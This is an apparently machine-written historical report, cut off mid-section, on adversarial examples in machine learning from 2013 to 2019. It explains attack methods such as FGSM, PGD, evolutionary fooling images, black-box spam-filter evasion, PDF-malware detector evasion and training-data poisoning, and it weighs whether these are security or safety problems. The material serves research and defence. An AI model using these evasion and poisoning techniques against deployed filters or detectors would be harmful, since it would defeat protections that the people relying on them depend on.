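# Adversarial Examples, 2013–2019: Their Discovery and the Question of Whether They Were a Security or a Safety Problem

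## What adversarial examples are, and what security and safety meant

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err. In most research from 2013 to 2019, it was an ordinary picture that the model had classified correctly, with a small change added. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. A Google network that had recognised the panda then labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

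Researchers generally agreed that adversarial examples exist and are easy to make, but disagreed about whether they are a flaw in what neural networks learn, a security threat, or a safety problem. All three camps drew on much the same experiments, so this section explains how adversarial examples work before discussing what "security" and "safety" meant.

### Classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, with one brightness value for each pixel, or three if the picture is in colour. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a score for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. The classifiers in this literature were mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large network has millions of weights.

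Training sets the network's weights. The training program feeds the network a labelled picture and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list giving the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. The program lowers the loss by slightly decreasing the weights whose entries are positive and increasing those whose entries are negative. After many passes over many pictures, the network correctly labels most of them, as well as most pictures of the same kind that were not in the training set.

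An attack uses the same calculus as training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker then adjusts the pixels in the direction of the gradient to increase the loss. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a picture of an airplane. The attacker finds the direction in which the probability of "cat" increases and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

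The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced. With θ for the weights, x for the picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss, the altered picture is

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Every pixel changes in a single step by the same amount, ε (epsilon), up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the picture back within the permitted distance from the original if a step takes it outside. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. Random noise pushes some pixels in the direction that increases the model's error and others in the opposite direction, so most of the effect cancels. According to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), models misclassify adversarial examples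 far more often than pictures with random noise added, even when the noise is much larger.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both activities into one expression:

min over θ of the average, over pictures, of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, the change added to the picture. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low despite that change. Adversarial training attempts to solve both problems together by training a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

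### Size, accuracy and access

Three collections of labelled pictures recur throughout this report. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. ImageNet contains millions of larger photographs and is by far the closest of the three to what a working vision system has to handle.

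"Small" needs a measure, and most papers used one of two. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change: square the change to each value, add the squares, take the root. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and an attacker alters each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The ℓ∞ size is 8. The ℓ2 size is 8 × √3072, or about 443. Now suppose the attacker leaves everything alone except one value, which goes from 0 to 255. Both sizes are 255. So the faint change spread over the whole picture is much the smaller of the two by one measure and much the larger by the other. (Papers also differ in their units. An ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ε of 0.3 common in work on MNIST is nearly a third of the full range.)

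Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the worst perturbation within ε that can be found, so the measured figure depends on how good the search is. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist perturbations of up to 8 levels. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network and the limit on the perturbation were the same in each attack, so the differences between the attacks came from the search. Robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred random samples are enough to estimate an average but not a worst case.

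The measure also averages the worst-case result near each picture over pictures drawn at random, so a model can score high and still fail every time on some pictures. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty defence papers that followed these small-perturbation rules, with a random test input, a change no larger than ε, and a score for how often the model errs.

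Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights but may be able to submit pictures and see the model's answers. Black-box attacks are possible because of transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. They can be only modestly weaker than white-box attacks. When Mądry and colleagues computed the seven-step attack on their CIFAR-10 network itself, the network's accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 64.2% when they computed the attack on a separately trained copy.

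### Three words and how people used them

People working on security start by assuming an intelligent opponent who looks for a weak point and, after each repair, looks for another. Their basic document is a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities.

Safety covers accidents as well, and for some writers it meant mainly accidents. The influential *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and took "AI safety" in public discussion to mean reducing the risk of accidents. One of its five problems, in which a system meets conditions unlike its training data and makes mistakes while remaining confident, is close to the problem of adversarial examples. The paper listed security separately, alongside privacy and fairness as related topics, and described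 it as the question of what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system. Under security, it cited a 2016 attack by Papernot and colleagues that used adversarial examples against image classifiers.

Eight months later OpenAI used both words in one sentence, writing that adversarial examples were a good aspect of security to work on because they were a concrete problem in AI safety that researchers could address in the short term. Its definition still required an attacker who had designed the input on purpose. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had coined the term for pictures perturbed to maximise a network's error, and its definition did not mention an attacker.

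The words "attack" and "defence" are weak evidence of what a researcher had in mind. Carlini and colleagues listed three reasons to study defences: to stop real attackers, to test how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machines still are from human perception. They used "defense" for all three, explaining in a footnote that this was for simplicity.

Later writers distinguished safety from security more firmly, on the basis of intent. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) associates safety largely with harm that needs no adversary and security with deliberate attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental corruption. It offers no protection against an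 eavesdropper who alters the message and recomputes the checksum; that requires cryptography and a secret key. The example shows clearly why the two problems need different remedies, but writers from 2013 to 2019 used the terms less consistently, and usage has not settled since. For example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers adversarial examples in a series of briefs on key concepts in AI safety.

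Alignment is narrower again, and concerns whether a system is trying to do what its designers or operators want. Some researchers on advanced AI had adopted this sense of the word by 2018. Under it, an aligned system can still misunderstand an instruction or get a fact wrong, because those are failures of knowledge or skill. Others used the word more broadly, for the whole task of getting good outcomes from powerful systems.

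### One misread stop sign

In 2017 a University of Michigan team put brightly coloured stickers on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, *Communications of the ACM* reported. Douglas Heaven opened his 2019 *Nature* feature, *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool*, with a self-driving car that accelerates into a junction because stickers made it misread a stop sign, then said that no such crash had happened. Cars had, however, misread signs that nobody had altered. Jalopnik's *Hackers Could Confuse Driverless Cars By Manipulating What They See* mentions a Carnegie Mellon professor whose Tesla mistook a highway junction sign for a 105 mph speed limit.

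Suppose, then, that a car's classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit and the car does not slow down.

A security engineer assumes that somebody chose the stickers deliberately, so the rarity of the failure is little comfort. If one sticker pattern in a million fools the classifier, random stickers will match it on about one sign in a million, but an attacker who has found it can use it at every junction, against every car that runs the same model. The engineer would therefore train the classifier to resist such patterns, make it hard to probe, and compare the camera's detections with a map of known stop signs, and would expect the attacker to adapt to whichever of these defenses the manufacturer picks.

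A safety engineer wants to know how often the car fails to stop, whatever the cause. Gilmer and colleagues point out that wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Since no detector is perfect, the designers must in any case build a control system that stays safe when the detector is wrong. Such a system would also help against stickers, whereas a classifier hardened against stickers does not help when a sign has blown over.

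The two remedies can also conflict. Gilmer and colleagues consider a classifier that resists tiny malicious changes better but reads unaltered signs less accurately, and they doubt that anyone should want it. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common attackers are and what they can do, so measuring the classifier alone is not enough to decide.

Alignment in the narrow sense fits the case badly, because the car's goal, insofar as it has one, is right and the fault lies in its perception. The broader sense fits better. Training rewarded the network for matching labels on a set of pictures, but its designers wanted it to recognise signs roughly as people do, and it learned to match the labels without learning to do that. The remedy would then lie in the training objective or the data, and researchers who saw adversarial examples as a flaw in learning looked there too.

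### 2013 to 2019 in outline

Work on evading spam filters goes back to at least 2004. The turning points for neural networks came later:

- **December 2013:** Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples in neural networks and name them.
- **December 2014:** Goodfellow and colleagues publish FGSM, which makes the examples cheap to produce and to train on.
- **February 2016:** Papernot and colleagues attack classifiers whose weights they cannot see.
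- **July 2016:** *Adversarial examples in the physical world* extends the attack to pictures that have been printed out and photographed.
- **June 2017:** Mądry and colleagues publish adversarial training with PGD, which becomes the defence that others measure themselves against. The Michigan stop sign follows within weeks.
- **Early 2018:** Several defences fall shortly after a leading conference, ICLR, has accepted them. As Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, recount, they relied on gradient masking: they hid the gradient from the attacker's search and left the errors in place.
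- **July 2018:** Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow among them, argue that the small-perturbation rules match no realistic attack they can find.
- **May 2019:** Researchers at MIT argue that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data that really do predict the label, though people do not notice them.

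## The first view, 2013–2015: a flaw in what networks learn

Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, while studying what the networks had learned. They reported two odd findings. The first was that random combinations of units deep inside a network were as easy to interpret as single units. Researchers had often read single units as detectors for something recognisable, such as white flowers, but this result gave them little reason to look for a "white flower unit". The second was that a change to the input too small to notice could alter the network's answer, and this finding soon drew much more attention than the first.

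### How the effect came to light

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, said in a Scale AI interview, *Christian Szegedy*, that he found adversarial examples in 2011 and left them "in my drawer" for almost two years. He and his manager had meant to write them up under a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he said he was too lazy to do it. Then, he recalled, Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper of assorted curiosities. Other contributors withdrew their parts, some because they found them too dull, and most of what remained was about adversarial examples.

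Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* gives a more flattering account of the delay, in which the Google team waited two years to make sure the effect was not an anomaly. Both accounts could be true. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. His earliest written record of the work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, in whose group he did his doctorate. He adds that Battista Biggio and colleagues were working on gradient-based attacks at about the same time and published earlier in 2013.

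According to Goodfellow, this drew little attention earlier because until about 2013 image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that one more was not surprising. A mistake on a nearly unchanged picture needed explaining only once classifiers began to match people on some standard tests.

### Searching for the nearest wrong label

Take a picture x made of n pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and choose a wrong label t. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change δ that makes the network answer t:

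minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here f(x) is the label that the network gives to x, and the last condition (the "box") keeps every pixel at a legal brightness. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, because the set of pictures that it labels t has no simple shape. So the authors turned the demand for label t into a penalty:

minimise c·|δ| + L(θ, x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

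The loss L is now measured against the wrong label, t, so it is small when the network gives t a high score. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises distance from x. If c is too high, the search stays close to x and may never reach t, and if it is too low, the search changes the picture more than necessary. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* therefore searched over c for a small change that still produced t, running box-constrained L-BFGS for each value. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation routine that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the loss curves, which gives better steps than the latest gradient alone. If the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, this would find the nearest picture labelled t. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is approximate and a smaller change may exist.

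The best-known results came from AlexNet, a widely used network trained on ImageNet. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes altering pictures of a school bus, a building and other things until AlexNet labelled every one of them "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065, a root-mean-square figure on a 0-to-1 scale, equal to about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. The differences had to be magnified tenfold to show them in print. The paper reports that the pictures were picked at random and that none were left out.

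On MNIST they compared the search with plain noise. Changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, left accuracy at 51%, although it made many of the digits hard for a person to read. The 0% is partly expected, since the search is designed to find changes that cause mistakes, so the small size of those changes is more informative. Changes of about the same size also worked against a simple linear classifier, which mattered a year later.

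### The guess about pockets

These results seemed to contradict the networks' success on test pictures, since a network that labels new photographs correctly should presumably give a photograph and its near-duplicate the same label. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" that are extremely improbable yet lie close to almost every picture. They compared the examples to the rational numbers. There is a fraction between any two points on a line, but a point chosen at random is almost certain not to be one. Likewise, a test set would practically never contain an adversarial example, but a directed search would find one near almost any picture. They said they did not know how often such examples occur.

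They also calculated, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. Small limits would have ruled out adversarial examples, but the limits they found were too large to do so, and they don't explain why the examples occur. The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), he objected that such a limit describes the function as a whole, whereas the puzzle is about what happens close to particular pictures.

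Shalizi suggested that the effect was unremarkable. Networks are trained to do well on pictures like those in the training set. Even ten million pictures leave big gaps around each one, and nothing in the training requires continuity inside the gaps, so the network "is doing exactly what it's designed to do". David Choi, a member of his audience, wondered whether the effect simply arises in very high dimensions, where most points may lie close to some boundary between labels. Five weeks later, a paper from Google made high dimension central to its explanation.

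### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each of the n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Its score for a picture is w·x. For a changed picture the score is

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

Suppose that no pixel may change by more than ε. The attacker gets the largest rise in the score by moving every pixel with a positive weight up by ε and every pixel with a negative weight down by ε, so that δ = ε·sign(w). Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight. If the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by

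w·δ = ε·m·n

The limit ε does not depend on how many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much this matters. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the figure in the panda example, then one value contributes only 0.00007, but all of them together contribute 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. In logistic regression, a common method in which the score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 10.5 against the correct answer lowers the classifier's confidence in it from 99% to about 0.3%.

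If each pixel instead changes by the same amount in a direction chosen by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total is 0.01 × 0.007 × √150,528, or about 0.03, and 99% confidence stays at 99%. The aligned change has 388 times the effect of this random one, although the two have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes. An MNIST digit has only 784 values, so even the aligned change would shift its score by just 0.055, which helps to explain why attacks on MNIST use a much larger ε.

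The unaltered picture's score, w·x, can also grow as pixels are added, so the attacker may have more to overcome. The algebra explains why an aligned change shifts the score more than random noise does, but experiments are needed to show whether that shift is large enough to outweigh w·x.

Deep networks are not linear, of course. But their designers had made them nearly so on purpose, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. A common unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore treated the loss near a picture as if it were linear:

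L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The same reasoning, with the gradient in place of the weights, leads to the fast gradient sign method. The method needs one gradient calculation, while L-BFGS needs many. It should work well only if the network is close to linear over a distance of ε, so "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presents the method's success as evidence that linearity explains adversarial examples.

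It succeeded on nearly everything they tried. In the table, the units of a maxout network output the largest of several linear functions, and the units of an RBF network respond only to inputs close to a stored template.

| Test pictures | Model | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | linear (softmax) classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
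| MNIST | shallow RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on mistakes |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% in wrong labels |

The maxout network misread only about 1% of unaltered digits. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of MNIST's whole brightness range, so the changes were visible, but people can still read the digits easily because they are essentially ink or no ink. The change to the panda was much subtler. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a 2015 post for KDnuggets, Goodfellow gives the network's confidence as 60% for "panda" before the change and 99% for "gibbon" after it. He adds that the change was too small to survive in the published 8-bit image. This particular attack altered the more precise numbers that the network takes as input, so nobody could have carried it out by sending an ordinary image file.

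Goodfellow and colleagues then tested the idea of pockets. They took a handwritten 4 and moved it step by step along the FGSM direction, recording the network's score for each digit. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Fine pockets would have produced scattered errors, with correct answers in between. Pockets also fitted badly with transferability, which the 2013 paper had reported. Two networks have no obvious reason to share tiny pockets, but if both resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, perturbations in the same directions should fool them both. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

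They ruled out two other explanations. One was that each network has its own quirks, so averaging several should cancel them out, but an average of twelve maxout networks still erred on 91.1% of the adversarial examples made against it. The other was that the networks hadn't learned what real digits look like, but one model that also learns this erred on 97.5%.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" made a strong case against fine pockets but a weaker one for linearity as the main cause. It conceded that its hypothesis did not account for all the maxout network's mistakes. The RBF network's low confidence fits this hypothesis, but RBF networks also generalise poorly. In the paper's experiments, deeper models with enough curvature to resist the attack could not fit even the training pictures well. Deep networks can in principle represent functions that resist small changes, which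 a purely linear classifier cannot. On this view, the fault lay in ordinary training, which does not require the network to learn such a function, and in the preference for networks that are easy to train.

### Images that mean nothing to people

Also in December 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) published *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Szegedy's team had looked for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune instead made "fooling images", which looked like nothing recognizable but which a network labelled with great confidence.

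Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm. It kept the best picture so far for each label, picked one of these pictures at random, altered it at random, and showed the result to the network. If the network scored the new picture higher for any label than that label's current best, the new picture replaced it. They ran the algorithm in two forms. In one, each pixel mutated separately, which produced pictures resembling television static. In the other, a small program drew the whole picture and the mutations changed the program, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

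On MNIST, it took fewer than 50 generations to evolve static that the network classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across its 1,000 labels was 21.59%, although 45 labels had reached 99%. In a quarter as many generations, the patterned images reached a median of 88.11%, about the same confidence AlexNet gives real photographs. People could not have named the objects, but once told the label they could often see what had triggered it. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of the sea. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that the networks respond to local features that distinguish one label from others and depend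 little on an object's overall structure.

They also tried adding the fooling images to the training set under a separate label and retraining the network. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of this did not help. On ImageNet, a single round cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the network had learned to spot the style of the program that drew them. When shown 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of program, it put 45 of them in the fooling class.

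Goodfellow and colleagues thought evolution was unnecessary for making fooling images. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so a nearly linear network should be confident about almost any strange input. They fed Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and in 98.35% of cases it gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A network trained on CIFAR-10 made this kind of error in 93.4% of cases, and about half of its false answers were "frog". Starting from noise, one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 label produced a fooling image for that label about three times in four. An RBF network made no such errors on the MNIST noise. They left open whether the one-step method would work with ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

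Shalizi compared the two kinds of result. Changes that people cannot see make a huge difference to the networks, while changes that people find enormous can make no difference. Whatever the networks use to sort pictures is very unlike what people use, even though networks and people agree on ordinary photographs.

### What the authors thought was at stake

Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "blind spots" in their 2013 paper, and they hoped to use them to train better networks. The words "attack", "attacker" and "security" do not occur in it. They compared their search with hard-negative mining, an established practice in computer vision of finding the examples a model gets wrong and giving them more weight in the next round of training. In a first trial on MNIST, mixing adversarial examples into the training set brought a small network's error on ordinary digits below 1.2%, compared with 1.6%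 using a standard penalty on large weights. The adversarial examples served as a form of regularisation, which helps a model do well on data it has not seen. Early readers outside the field also took the paper to be about a defect. *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, a 2014 item by mikejuk on the technology site Slashdot, called the blind spots "frankly astonishing".

Goodfellow and colleagues thought it unfair to single out deep networks, because linear classifiers have the same weakness, but they made a harsher criticism, that even classifiers that do excellently on test pictures have not learned the concepts that determine the right label. They called what these classifiers build a "Potemkin village", a convincing front that fails on inputs that rarely occur in nature. The adversary in their paper is an imaginary opponent in a training game, and the benefit they emphasised was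 again accuracy on unaltered digits, where training on FGSM examples cut a maxout network's error from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow told Popular Science that such networks were like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums but was watching people's reactions to know when to stop tapping.

Some of this early work did consider real attackers. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that an evolutionary algorithm would produce recognisable pictures, and nearly all of their paper is about how machine vision differs from human vision. But near the end they imagine someone getting past a security camera with white noise in place of a face, or manipulating image-search rankings with background patterns that visitors do not notice. They also mention driverless cars.

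In a 2015 KDnuggets post, Goodfellow responded to the objection that adversarial examples do not matter because they do not occur in practice. He agreed that they are very unlikely to arise naturally, but gave two reasons to study them. The first was that training on them makes a model more accurate on ordinary inputs. He then added that they can occur when there is an adversary, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter.

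## The security view: an attacker probing a deployed system

Goodfellow mentioned spammers in 2015 as an extra reason to study adversarial examples. Another group of researchers had started from the problem of spammers more than ten years earlier. Statistical learning normally assumes that the inputs a classifier meets in use come from the same source as its training data. A working spam filter breaks that assumption because spammers lose money and rewrite their messages in response. Accuracy on held-out test data therefore stops being a good guide to the filter's performance soon after it is deployed.

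### Spam filters, 2004 and 2005

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter used naive Bayes, the standard method at the time. It gives each word a weight, the logarithm of how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the weights. This sum has the same weakness as the one in Goodfellow's linear explanation. As an invented example, suppose a message scores 12, the filter blocks anything above zero, and the spammer knows some words that are ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each added word lowers the score by the logarithm of 10, about 2.3, so six of them get the message through.

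In the experiment, the spammer gained 20 units for getting a message through and lost one for each added word, so the spammer would add up to 20 words. The filter missed 94 of the 481 unaltered spam messages, and all 481 after the spammer added words.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for this. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages the spammer could have disguised as this one at the lowest cost, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. This recovery depended on generous assumptions, since the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and the spammer believed that the filter was still plain naive Bayes. When the researchers let the two sides keep responding to each other, their strategies never settled. The filter began to treat the words that the spammer added as signs of spam,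 the spammer dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Their spammer can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrive. The attack starts with a legitimate message that gets through and a spam message the spammer wants to send, and lists the words in which they differ. It then removes differences one at a time, or replaces two with a single new one, keeping each change only if the message still gets through. Each successful step brings the message one word closer to the spam. For linear filters, Lowd and Meek proved that when no further step works, the message differs from the spam by at most twice as many words as necessary to get through.

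Lowd and Meek tried the attack on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words to choose from, the median attack on a naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and needed about 261,000 test messages. With 1,000 words picked at random, it changed 31 words and needed about 23,000 test messages. In 16% of the runs against this filter, the attack could not start because the search found no word whose change altered the classification. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that helping spammers might seem counterproductive, but thought that finding classifiers' weaknesses was the only way to fix them.

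### Sorting the attacks

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks by three properties. The first is whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only probes the trained system. The second is whether the attacker wants to get something harmful accepted (an integrity attack) or to cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable (an availability attack). The third is whether the attacker cares about one particular input or will use any that works. Adversarial examples are integrity attacks on a trained system, so they are only some of the attacks this scheme covers.

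Huang, Joseph and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), described a different kind of attack, which targets the filter's training data. The attacker sends e-mails full of ordinary dictionary words to a user of the spam filter SpamBayes. The filter trains on them as spam, gives ordinary words high spam scores, and starts to block legitimate mail. The user then turns the filter off and sees the advertisements it would have blocked. Barreno and colleagues, in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), thought that anyone who hoped to use machine learning as a general tool had a duty to find out how it performs under such conditions.

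### Biggio's gradient attack

By 2013 some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion. As Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tested it with the most aggressive attack they could think of. Only 0.025% of the malicious files got past a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the SVM's complicated mathematical transformation was too hard to invert.

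Biggio argued that an attacker does not need to invert the classifier, because the gradient shows which changes to the input matter. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), by Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues, came out some months before Szegedy's paper. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), earlier work on evasion had not covered most of the interesting nonlinear classifiers, such as neural networks.

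Let g(x) be the classifier's score for an input x, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the attacker has changed and d_max is the most that the attacker can afford. The attack works the way PGD would four years later, with repeated small steps, here down the gradient of g.

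Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Biggio's attacker keeps modifying the file after the label has changed, pushing the classifier's score g as low as the limit on modifications allows. If the file only just passed, the defender could catch it by moving the threshold slightly.

Following the gradient can also lead to a dead end, either a flat region or a part of the input space where the classifier saw no training data and its score means little. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term:

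minimise g(x) − λ · (estimated density of legitimate inputs at x)

The larger λ is, the more the attack prefers inputs that resemble real legitimate ones. The authors called this mimicry.

They first demonstrated the attack on MNIST, against a linear SVM that had learned to tell 3s from 7s from 100 training digits. The attack made the classifier label a 3 as a 7 while changing the image's total brightness by at most 5,000 levels, about 2.5% of the maximum possible. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7 without mimicry, and like a mixture of the two digits with it. The changes were visible, and the method was not designed to hide them.

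The PDF experiment was closer to a real attack. The classifier counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only increase the counts. With the detector set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack kept adding the most heavily weighted keyword until its count reached the cap of 100, then moved on to the next.

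An attacker who did not know the classifier's parameters did nearly as well by collecting 100 files, labeling them with the real detector, training a substitute model on the labeled files and attacking the substitute.

The neural networks, which had one hidden layer, initially seemed much more robust than the SVMs because of their output function. Its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), where g is the network's output, between 0 and 1. This factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.0001 when it is 99.99% confident, so for most malicious files the gradient was nearly zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. The mimicry term gave the attack another direction to move in, and the networks became much easier to evade. Gradient masking later made several defences seem to work for a similar reason.

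### Naming the opponent

The spam and PDF experiments each have an explicit threat model.

| | Dalvi and colleagues | Lowd and Meek | Biggio and colleagues (PDF files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get spam through while the gain exceeds the cost | Get spam through with as few changes as possible | Have malware accepted with as much margin as possible |
| Knowledge | The whole filter | Which messages get through, and a list of likely words | Either the whole detector, or its features, its type and 100 labelled files |
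| Capability | Add words, or swap synonyms | Add or remove words | Add keywords, up to a limit |

The attacker's task limits what they can change. Spam must still sell something and malware must still run, but neither has to look unchanged to a person. Biggio and Roli think the main misconception deep-learning researchers brought to the subject is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They recommend plotting a classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack. The plot can show that one classifier is more accurate than another on unaltered inputs but less accurate once an attacker can change the inputs slightly.

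Security researchers also distinguish reactive from proactive defence. Spam filtering was mostly reactive, with each improvement coming after an attack had succeeded. Filters caught suspicious words, so around 2005 spammers put their text into images. Developers responded with filters that recognised known images and read the text inside them, and spammers added visual noise to defeat the text readers. A proactive designer writes down a threat model before release, simulates the attacks it allows, and fixes what fails. Biggio and Roli still see a place for reaction, such as retraining on newly caught spam, because no designer can anticipate every attack and in some applications reacting is cheaper.

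### The saliency-map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, applied this framework to deep networks. They ranked attackers by goal, from lowering the network's confidence to making it assign a specific wrong label to a specific input. They also ranked attackers by knowledge. The strongest has the network and its training data, while weaker ones can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or only observe other people's inputs and outputs. The paper compares these last two to standard kinds of attack on a cipher. Its motivating examples include spam and a driverless car that fails to stop at an altered stop sign.

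Their own attacker knows the network's structure and weights but doesn't need the training data. The attack changes as few pixels as possible but may change each one completely. They thought this would suit malware, where an attacker can't change every feature slightly, as one can with the pixels of a photograph.

The attack first computes how each of the network's outputs responds to each pixel. For a pixel i and a target label t, let a be the rate at which the score for t rises as the pixel gets brighter, and b the combined rate for all the other labels. The pixel's saliency is

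S(i) = a · |b| if a is positive and b is negative, and 0 otherwise

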